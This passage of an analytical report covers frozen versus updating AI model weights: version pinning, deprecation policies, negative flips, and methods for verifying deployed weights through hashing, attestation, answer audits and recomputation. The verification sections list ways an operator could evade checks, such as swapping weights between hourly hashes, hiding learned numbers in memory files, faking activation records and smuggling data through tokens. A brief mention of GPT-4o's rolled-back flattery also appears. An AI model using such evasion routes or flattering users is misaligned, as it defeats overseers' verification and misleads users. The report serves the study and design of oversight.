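| A tenth of the data, continuous updates | 14.2% |

The delay does more harm if use is growing fast. If a company's data double every 60 days, the model in use is half a doubling behind on average and makes about 5% more errors. The delay also does more harm if old data lose their value quickly, as when a new kind of fraud appears that a model may not learn to recognise from notes.

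Hagiu and Wright's model also gives a dollar value for faster learning. Suppose two new firms learn at the rate in the earlier example, but one firm's product improves while customers are using it and the other's improves only in the next period. The slower firm would win if its product were 82 cents better in other respects. Against a rival that had already finished learning, it would need to be $2.63 better. In the model, learning during use also means that customers have to guess how many other people will choose each product. If they all expect the incumbent to win, it can beat an entrant that would have served them better.

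A system can learn faster without changing its weights. In the Cliqz experiment, the researchers held the algorithm's parameters fixed and varied only the stored records it could consult, so everything the search engine gained from its users came from external memory. An AI company could similarly let a frozen model consult a shared library of lessons from many customers, provided the company had their permission and removed anything private.

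Cursor also needs to update its model quickly, because its training works best on fresh attempts. It gets these by releasing tested checkpoints often, and the weights stay fixed while each version is in use.

The founders of Engram, which trains adapters for teams, make the strongest commercial claim for learning quickly. One of them, Dan Biderman, told Sequoia Capital that there will consistently be tasks that general models won't do well for another three to six months, and that a model that learns from a team's own work can be useful in the meantime. He gave no measurements to support this. If he is right, the advantage on any one task is temporary, and a company would have to keep finding new tasks to stay ahead.

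A strict freeze costs more, because a company could then use even excellent data only through notes and software.

Freezing may also weaken a vendor's hold on its customers. An assistant with frozen weights can save what it learns as text notes, which transfer between models more easily than adapters do. If the vendor lets customers export these notes, they can take much of that learning to a competitor. The vendor then loses some protection against competition, but the assistant does the customer's work just as well.

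## Why business customers ask for pinned versions

A pinned version is a named model version that a customer keeps using until the customer chooses to switch or the provider withdraws it. Businesses that build software on an AI model often want one, even when a newer version scores better on benchmarks. They have fitted their prompts, programs and procedures to how one version behaves, and they want to check that these still work before the model changes, which has little to do with concern about dangerous abilities.

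### What breaks when a model changes

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims into "pay", "refuse" and "ask a person", and the provider replaces it with a better model under the same name. The old version rambled, so the insurer asked for brevity three times in its prompt. The new version follows instructions more closely, so it leaves out the policy number to keep its answers short. It also sometimes writes "pay in full", which the insurer's software rejects because it expects the single word "pay".

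Other damage takes longer to appear. The insurer's test results and its risk committee's approval both apply to a model it no longer uses. If a customer disputes a decision made in March, the insurer can't rerun the claim on the version it used then.

This problem is nearly as old as commercial chatbots. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that far less of the June version's code would run as written, largely because the model had started putting formatting marks around it. Those marks, which a person would hardly have noticed, would have caused a program that ran the code directly to fail.

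In InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis distinguishes a stable API, the interface through which a customer's software calls a model, from stable behaviour. A new model can accept the same requests and return answers in the same format, but refuse different things, choose different tools or take longer. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) counts an update that silently changes already validated behaviour among the ways a deployed system can go wrong, and recommends testing behaviour again at every update.

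One business customer described the worry in a forum post, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The customer's system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes were a serious risk. The customer asked Google for a date so that it could plan its tests, but did not object to the successor.

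### Negative flips

A case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip. Average accuracy hides such cases. Imagine that the insurer tries both versions on 1,000 old claims:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, because the new version fixes 60 cases and breaks 40. But the insurer relied on the 900 cases that worked, and 4.4% of those now fail:

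negative flip rate = cases the new version broke ÷ cases the old version got right = 40 ÷ 900

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the rate this way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the cases instead, which would give 4.0%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. Here that share is 40 out of 80, so half of the errors the insurer now sees are new.

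The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to the number of breakages. If accuracy rises from 900 to 920 correct cases out of 1,000, the new version could have broken anywhere from none to 80 of the cases the old one got right. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, it would break about 72, which is 8% of those 900 cases.

The rate varies widely in real updates. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates reaching more than 60% for some updates of openly available models, with more flips when the new model is only slightly better. The study found many flips in summarisation, where it used a continuous score that can fall slightly even when the summary is still usable. But in one comparison, Llama 2 scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama 1 and had a negative flip rate of 10.3%.

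Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, or by combining several models. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues treated the task as improving the model while keeping the negative flip rate within a fixed limit. *MUSCLE* uses an adapter trained for compatibility with the old model. In the Llama comparison, this cut the negative flip rate to 6.1% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, but in an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, the rate rose from 3.1% to 3.3%.

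A customer can't retrain the provider's model, so it has to find the flips itself. Checking only the answers the model seems unsure about could miss some, because *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that image classifiers sometimes flip on cases where they are highly confident. *No Universal Signal* found no universal predictor of flips in language models. The customer therefore needs to test enough of its own cases. If the insurer tried only 50 claims, it would expect two breakages but would have about a 13% chance of seeing none.

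Randomness makes the comparison harder, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Customers used to reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic has removed the setting from the newest version of its API, and Google has deprecated it. A careful customer now has to run each case several times on both versions to distinguish a real change between them from chance.

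The insurer could also run both versions side by side and have a person review the claims on which their results differ. In the example, that person would review at least 100 claims in every 1,000, including all 40 breakages. The insurer would have to pay for two models, and the arrangement would end when the provider withdrew the old one.

### What the providers promise

All the large providers sell named versions, but they differ in how they retire them. OpenAI and Google publish their rules for developers, as does Microsoft, which resells other companies' models through its cloud service. Anthropic publishes its rules in *Model deprecations*.

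| Provider | Notice before withdrawal | Requests after withdrawal | How long versions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail | 16 months for GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1, 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google, developer API | A month or less for several models in autumn 2026 | Often go to a newer model | 8 weeks for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
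| Google Cloud, as of May 2026 | Google sets the date after the next stable version appears | Usually fail | About 12 to 16 months |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | Go to a newer model or fail, depending on the customer's settings and contract | Usually 18 months |

OpenAI does not always give six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it told customers that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January, three months later. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it stop working too. Microsoft, by contrast, will keep some fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until October 2027, a year and a half after it retired the base version.

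Google's developer API offers the weakest pin. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August, but on 8 October it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The weights of 3.7 may never have changed, but customers whose programs requested it by its exact name got a different model. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Google Cloud still listed 3.7 Flash by name on 16 November, so how long a version lasts can depend on which Google service the customer uses.

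The same thing is about to happen to Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October. From 15 December, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. Google says existing software will keep working but warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which can raise costs and cause delays. The change was harder on customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September Google said that it had not deprecated the 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro, and on 1 December it began sending that model's requests to another model, which handles some of them differently.

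Whether a failed request is better than a substitute model depends on the job. An autocomplete tool should probably carry on with the new model. An insurer may prefer an obvious failure to weeks of claims decided by a model it has not tested. Microsoft's approach seems best because it lets customers choose for standard deployments, though it doesn't extend the old version's expiry date for anyone. A deployment can be set to upgrade when a new default appears, to upgrade when the old version expires, or to never upgrade and stop working when that version expires.

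Resellers can also substitute models on their own initiative. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer of the cloud company Vercel suspected from his own benchmarks that he was paying for one model and getting another. Vercel confirmed that it had switched requests for Gemini 3 Pro to version 3.1 because many customers relied on the model and would otherwise have had an outage. The value of a pin therefore depends on how well the customer can check which model is responding.

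### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The most vocal demand for an old model came from ChatGPT users, not businesses. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Willison observed at the time that losing a model without warning could be unpleasant for someone who relied on it for life advice.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and needed more time to move important uses, such as creative work, to other models. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers who call dated GPT-4o snapshots through the API have until January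 2027.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Free users could not select the model, so the percentage understates demand among those who could. Some of the 100,000 were deeply attached to it. One wrote that any model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. The #keep4o movement called the withdrawal a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) and complained about the short notice.

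These users came closer than most businesses to wanting a model that never changes, and they valued GPT-4o for its manner. OpenAI offered them settings for warmth and enthusiasm in newer models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, but many evidently did not accept these as a substitute. However, OpenAI had to roll back GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, so their loyalty is a poor guide to whether keeping a model is good for its users.

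### How many businesses stay on old versions

None of these providers seems to publish how many business customers pin a version or how long they stay on it, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 that stayed available until October 2026, more than three years. Old models take up computing capacity, and Anthropic says it retires them to make room for new ones. A provider would probably not keep serving a model for years if nobody paid to use it. When Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September, it said this would help maintain capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows".

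Some customers stay on an old model version because they can't move to a newer one. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app says it must process its data in Canada, where none of the recommended replacements seemed to run. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available there on 9 November. The developer had wanted to upgrade all along, so counting it as a supporter of frozen weights would be a mistake.

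By contrast, the six-week half-life of models on Vercel is good evidence that many developers want improvements quickly. However, it measures traffic, not customers. A company that launches a new product on the latest model adds to the traffic of new models even if its older products keep their existing ones. In addition, Vercel's customers are software developers, who can usually change models more easily than an insurer can.

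Automatic routing is weaker evidence. Microsoft sells a router that picks a model for each request from a changing pool. In August 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and dropped four older models. Customers with the default settings got the new pool automatically, while those who had restricted the router to chosen models did not. InfoQ suspects that most teams never touched that setting. If so, they may have accepted the changes unknowingly. The router reports which model answered each request, so customers can find out afterwards.

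### Wanting to choose the date

The insurer's example shows why a customer might refuse an upgrade today and want it next month. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day. Its staff already check the kinds of claim that the old version gets wrong, and each check costs $2. An unexpected error costs $50.

| | Expected errors | Unexpected errors | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 0 | $200 |
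| New version, switched overnight | 40 | 40 | $2,080 |
| New version, after testing and new checks | 80 | 0 | $160 |

The better model is ten times as expensive as the old one on the first day, but it becomes cheaper once the insurer knows where it fails. Each day the insurer waits to upgrade costs it $40. If testing costs $4,000, the upgrade takes 100 days to pay for itself. In autumn 2026, new versions of the leading models usually came out every seven to eleven weeks, so the next version would usually arrive before then. The insurer would do better to skip some versions and test once for every two or three improvements.

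Pinning is therefore evidence that businesses will forgo some improvement for some months when a change is expensive to check, but not that they would accept a model that never improves. The longer a business waits, the more it loses each day, as a developer does between releases, until switching is worth the cost of testing. The insurer also loses little by pinning as long as it can switch versions when it likes. Under a strict freeze on everyone's models, it could not switch to a version that had learned from use, however much better that version was.

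A customer could pin one version even of a model that learns every night, if the provider saved that night's checkpoint and kept serving it. Other customers could keep using the changing model. This would cost the provider more, because customers who pinned different nights could not share one set of weights. A provider with many pinned customers therefore has a commercial reason to release fewer versions. That reason supports freezing the weights between versions, but not a strict freeze.

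Businesses that want a model never to change can already run an openly available one on their own computers for as long as they like. Businesses that do this may also want privacy or lower costs, so counting them would not measure how many want a permanent freeze.

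## How to verify that deployed weights have not changed

The Vercel customer who suspected he was getting the wrong model had only his own benchmark scores as evidence. Most promises to keep weights fixed are just as hard for outsiders to check.

For stronger evidence, evaluators can fingerprint the weights they tested, the serving hardware can report the fingerprint of the weights it loads, and an outsider can compare the two. Outsiders can also test the deployed model's answers. Apple already runs most of the hardware checks in a commercial service, but an operator that owns the machines and is determined to cheat could probably still bypass those checks.

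### From a tested file to a signed statement

Suppose the insurer wants to check that the model sorting its claims has the weights that evaluators tested. The evaluators start by running the weight files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The weights can't be recovered from the hash, so the developer can publish it. The evaluators have to compute it themselves from the copy they tested, because a developer could otherwise submit one model for testing and supply the hash of another.

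Someone then has to sign and record the hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. One digital signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NVIDIA signs model versions this way. If the signer has kept the private key safe, a valid signature shows who issued the list and that the files still match it. It doesn't show that any server is using those files, and a developer could also sign a second, untested model. The evaluators should therefore sign the list too, and both signatures should go into a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

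Next, the server has to hash the weights it loads. The program that does this could report a false result, so something has to check it too. A chip hashes the first piece of startup software before running it, that software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the program that loads the weights. The insurer has to trust the chip and all the approved software. The operator can't swap the weights file unnoticed, but it could still use any feature of the approved software that changes the weights after loading.

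The chip then signs the measurements with a private key that is supposed never to leave it. This is called remote attestation. The signed statement includes a random number that the insurer has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old one. The insurer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the key. An operator that extracted the key could sign false statements about the weights.

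Finally, the insurer's software compares the signed measurements with the log and sends no claims if they differ. It also encrypts each claim so that only the attested machine can read it. Otherwise, the operator could show the insurer one machine and process the claims on another.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested using such hashes to prove that a deployed model is the one evaluators tested. They considered the problem solved in principle and thought a working version was one to four years away.

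### What a matching file does not prove

There are at least four ways for an operator to answer with different weights while the hash of the base file still matches:

| What the operator does | Why the file still matches | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes weights in memory after loading them | The copy on disk stays the same | The serving software, to confirm that it can't write to the weights |
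| Loads an adapter | The adapter is a separate file | Every file of learned numbers, and the settings that say which ones are active |
| Computes with hidden offsets, as in In-Cell Learning | Rounding the weights gives back the stored codes | The software that turns stored codes into working weights, and any extra file it reads |
| Sends some requests to another machine | The attested machine has not changed | Which machine can decrypt each request |

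An operator could also hash the weights in memory at intervals, such as every hour, but it could then load other weights in between and restore the originals before the next check. Approving only software that has no way to change weights prevents this, but somebody has to inspect the software before it is first approved and again after every update. Providers often update serving software to make it faster or fix faults, and most of these updates have nothing to do with the weights.

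A rule that forbids new weights but allows notes has to distinguish between the two, which is hard. An operator could store a soft prompt, like the safety patches that Arif and colleagues trained, in a "memory" file and truthfully say it had added no adapter. Models like Titans make the distinction even harder because they store what they read in a small network.

One workable rule would require everything a model carries over from earlier sessions to be ordinary text. The approved software would convert this text into tokens from the model's normal vocabulary and refuse to load any learned numbers other than the approved weights. An operator could still save the results of processing a long text for reuse, because a checker could reproduce them from the text and the approved weights. The insurer's assistant could keep a file of lessons about unusual claims and rewrite it every night without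 changing its attested weights. The notes could still make the assistant less careful, so somebody would have to read them.

Protected servers can hold such notes. Google's Private AI Compute service processes personal data in a sealed part of the company's cloud. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer for the service in September. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the layer is meant to give assistants continuity across a user's devices.

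### Trusted hardware in commercial use

The largest public example of the whole chain is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server runs only code that Apple has signed and can't load new code while running. The model's files have the same kind of protection. Nobody can log in remotely, not even Apple's engineers during an outage. Apple publishes the measurements of every software release in a log that it can't alter unnoticed, and makes the software available for inspection within 90 days. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log.

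The system also makes it hard to treat one user differently. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and the part of the request that Apple's routing equipment can read doesn't identify the user. The same design would help verify frozen weights, because an operator that can't tell which requests come from an auditor can't use the approved model for those requests alone.

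Apple built this system to protect privacy. It does not enforce a freeze, because Apple alone decides which software its devices will trust and can deploy a new model whenever it likes by adding a release to the log. Outsiders could see that something had changed, but no evaluator has to agree first. The system could enforce a freeze if devices also required an evaluator's signature, and they already do this kind of check.

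In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the parts, which include Intel processors, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and NVIDIA parts provide confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts data while a chip works on it, so the machine's owner can't read or alter it. This is a considerable advance on late 2024, when Scher and Thiergart noted that NVIDIA's version worked on only one AI chip at a time.

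Other companies are following. In September the Canadian AI company Cohere said it could run models for business customers without being able to see their data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company also plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it leaks nothing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* covered the first of Google's own AI chips to offer confidential computing, in November. These products are also meant to keep data private, but the same measurements could show which weights a machine had loaded.

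Attestation has a serious weakness when the operator is the suspect. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server defeats these protections, in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an operator could issue false attestations until the manufacturer found out and revoked it. Scher and Thiergart point out that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a careless administrator or remote hacker has not changed the weights, but weaker evidence that a company is not running different weights in its own building.

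It also matters who controls the attestation keys. The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gave Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owned the keys. The version in Google's data centres partly addresses this objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that security hardware from at least two independent vendors must confirm the software on any part that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the service, and doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It uses ordinary auditors too, and Apple (2026) published a report in which Ernst & Young examined its controls over how it prepared servers for the service in the year to April 2026.

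### Testing the answers

A customer can look for changed weights without the provider's help by checking whether the answers look like they came from the expected model. This is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different ways, for example with different temperatures or their own system prompts.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the model. An answer is surprising if the model gives its tokens low probabilities. They calculate:

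score = (total surprise − surprise the model would expect) ÷ standard deviation

The researchers adjust the temperature in this calculation until the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. They then count the answers that still score above 3. In one of their tests, honest configurations rarely produced more than seven such answers out of 200, so the method raised an alarm at eight.

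They tried this on 26 honest services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. To measure detection, they replaced about 10% of the answers with another model's. For Qwen3.8-27B, the chance of detection was:

| Model that replaced it | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
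|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. Any business could afford to repeat it every day, and the method works well for catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model.

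This method is much less suitable for detecting a model that learns in use. The previous release was already the hardest to detect, and an updated model resembles the original even more closely. A weight update also affects every answer a little, and the method deliberately adjusts for shifts that all the answers share. Some services in the study ran versions whose weights the provider had compressed to about four bits each, and these nearly always passed on short answers.

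The test also requires a copy of the weights, so a customer can't use it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Model Equality Testing, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, needs only two sets of answers. It measures how far the two sets differ, character by character or token by token, and tests whether chance could account for the difference (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025). The insurer could save a set of answers on the day it approved a model and compare them with new ones every month. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy, and checks where each answer ranks among many that the copy gives to the same prompt.

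Both methods work poorly when they have to allow for legitimate variation. Mei and colleagues adapted them to their own conditions, and with 200 requests neither detected a 10% substitution in short answers. These methods were rivals to their own, so a more careful adaptation might do better. Still, a customer without the weights should not expect such a test to reveal a small update.

### Recomputing a sample

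A checker that has the approved weights can run a stronger test if the provider discloses the random seed its software used to pick tokens. The checker can then repeat the calculation and predict almost every token.

Karvonen and colleagues do this for a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds random noise to each token's score and takes the highest total. The checker gives the approved model the provider's answer and calculates, for each token:

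gap = highest total − total for the token the provider returned

The gap is zero when the two tokens match, as more than 98% did in the experiments. Small differences remain because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which varies with how busy the server is. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working data less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

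The researchers did not test weight updates, but we can roughly estimate how many tokens a checker would need to detect one. Suppose an honest server disagrees with the checker on 2% of tokens, and an update raises this to 3%. If tokens are independent, the checker needs about 3,700 of them to detect the update 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the update raises the disagreement only to 2.1%, the checker needs about 315,000 tokens. Checking that many is still practical, but different chips and serving software can shift the honest rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, and more data would not help the checker tell such a shift from an update.

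Removing the rounding differences would solve this, since any mismatch would then be suspicious. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that generates text in the usual fast way, checks it with a reproducible calculation, and redoes any part that doesn't match. Operators can turn this on for just the requests that need it. The checker also has to copy many details of the provider's software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of programs that skip the random draw when only one token is possible. If the checker's program doesn't skip it too, the two programs' random numbers will no longer match.

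A provider can instead send compressed records of the model's internal activity along with its answers. Karvonen and colleagues used such records to detect four-bit compression after as few as two tokens. But a provider could write an answer with updated weights, run the text through the approved model and send the records from that run. A provider that wants to save money has little reason to do this, because it still has to run the full model. One that wants the benefit of learning might well pay for the second run, so a frozen-weight norm would need the version with shared random numbers.

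In theory, cryptography could replace these checks. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a machine did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

### Customers, regulators and rival states

The best method depends on who is checking and what the other side will let them see:

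| | Customer and provider | Regulator and company | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful check | Attestation if the provider offers it, otherwise tests of answers | Recomputing random samples, with inspections | Hashing all traffic and recomputing samples later |
| Main cost | Cents per audit for an open model | Staff, and a little extra computing | New equipment, storage and guarded buildings |
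| Secrecy problem | Small, since hashes don't reveal weights | Inspectors work close to the weights and to users' messages | Each side fears that the other will steal its models |
| What exists | Apple's service and tests on real providers | Experiments on models with up to 30 billion weights | A design |

A regulator, unlike a customer, can require a company to keep the approved weights on a separate machine in the company's own building and recompute answers there, so the weights never leave. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the model can process a finished answer all at once. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times faster, so rechecking 1% of all answers would take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% as much computation as producing them all.

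Checking a random sample of answers can detect even rare violations. If 1% of the answers came from other weights and each check is reliable, checking 300 answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

This works only if the records are genuine. A company could answer users with updated weights, later run the same questions through the approved model, and show the regulator only the approved model's answers. To prevent this, the company could hash and log each answer when it sends it, and users could compare the log with what they received. Sharif has proposed an internet standard under which a provider would sign every output together with details of the model that produced it. The regulator could also send requests under an ordinary customer's name. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would help too, because secretly running a second set of weights takes several people.

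Verification between two states is harder, because each may distrust chips made by the other or its allies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids relying on such chips. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, while the host state stored the data. Later the inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data for recomputation in a secure facility. If one in 1,000 records was false, inspectors who checked 3,200 random hashes would have a 96% chance of detecting false records.

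Each side would watch the devices through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable but cannot change it. The host could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the host had not tampered with the hashes. If the host had declared a set of approved weights, answers from updated weights would not match when the facility recomputed them.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers. The worst remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because recomputation has to tolerate small differences, a host could hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in each token. With a data centre of 200,000 AI chips running at full capacity, the host could smuggle out a terabyte in under three days, enough for a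 large model. Making answers exactly reproducible would close most of this leak, so the same engineering would help both regulators and states.

States could start with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as inspectors in the data centre, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They also suggest tamper-proof version histories, which could show that a deployed model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. That would suit an agreement that limited updates without banning them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing as potentially very useful for such agreements, though the physical attacks are a greater worry when the operator is a government.

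These methods apply only to machines that inspectors know about. A state could keep frozen weights in every declared data centre and let a copy learn in a hidden one, and a company could do the same with a model that only its own staff use. Scher and Thiergart would therefore begin by tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, which is a much larger task than comparing hashes.

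## How existing rules treat AI that changes after approval

Even when regulators can tell that a model's weights have changed, they have to decide which changes to permit. Medical regulators faced this question early because makers of AI devices wanted to improve products that the law treated as finished. The European Union has since written rules for other high-risk AI, and the US military has rules for weapons. None of these rules ban updates, but makers usually have to plan them in advance or have the new version assessed before using it.

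### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise AI software for diagnosing or treating patients before a company can sell it. The agency calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use, and "adaptive" if it may change as it processes new data. All the AI medical software that the FDA had reviewed by 2020 was locked, according to *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke et al., 2020).

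Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AEGIS* in October that AI devices on the market are generally locked. There seems to be no public example of an authorised device that learns continuously in use. One could exist without the FDA's public list showing it, because the entries give only the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, as Alshahrani (2026) explains in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

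The law encourages makers to keep devices fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new submission. For most AI devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This process took a median of 151 days in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, a maker that retrained its model every quarter would have a second version ready before the FDA had decided on the first.

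A locked device can also become less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. The FDA's database of adverse events can't show a gradual decline, because there is no single event to report. Afdideh and colleagues tested software that looks for the underlying changes by comparing new patients' data with data from the hospital where a sepsis prediction model was trained. With samples of at least 500 patients, it detected every switch to a second hospital and raised no false alarms. It can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease, which could be just as harmful.

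### What a change control plan allows

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

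- a description of each planned change and the performance the changed device should achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

The maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) describes the update. The retrained model had to meet the same targets as the original for recognising the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. The model stays frozen between versions, and a regulator approves the tests beforehand.

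The plan must keep the device within its intended use, as Healthcare Dive notes, so Fibresolve's maker could not use its plan to add a test for lung cancer. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) says that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. But the FDA's guidance does cover changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". The maker would have to specify those changes in advance and automate the tests in the protocol.

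If a manufacturer breaks the plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. An AI company that broke a promise not to change a pinned version would face no consequences this specific.

The guidance leaves it to makers to propose pass marks. AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built, shows how these could work. Their original sepsis model caught 72.3% of cases, and they allowed retrained versions to fall at most 1.5 percentage points below that. When they deliberately contaminated the training data, one version caught only 70.2%:

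0.723 − 0.702 = 0.021, which is more than 0.015

AEGIS therefore sent it to clinicians for review instead of approving it. Because the comparison is always with the original model, small losses can't add up unnoticed over many updates. The thresholds were only examples, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

### How many devices have a plan

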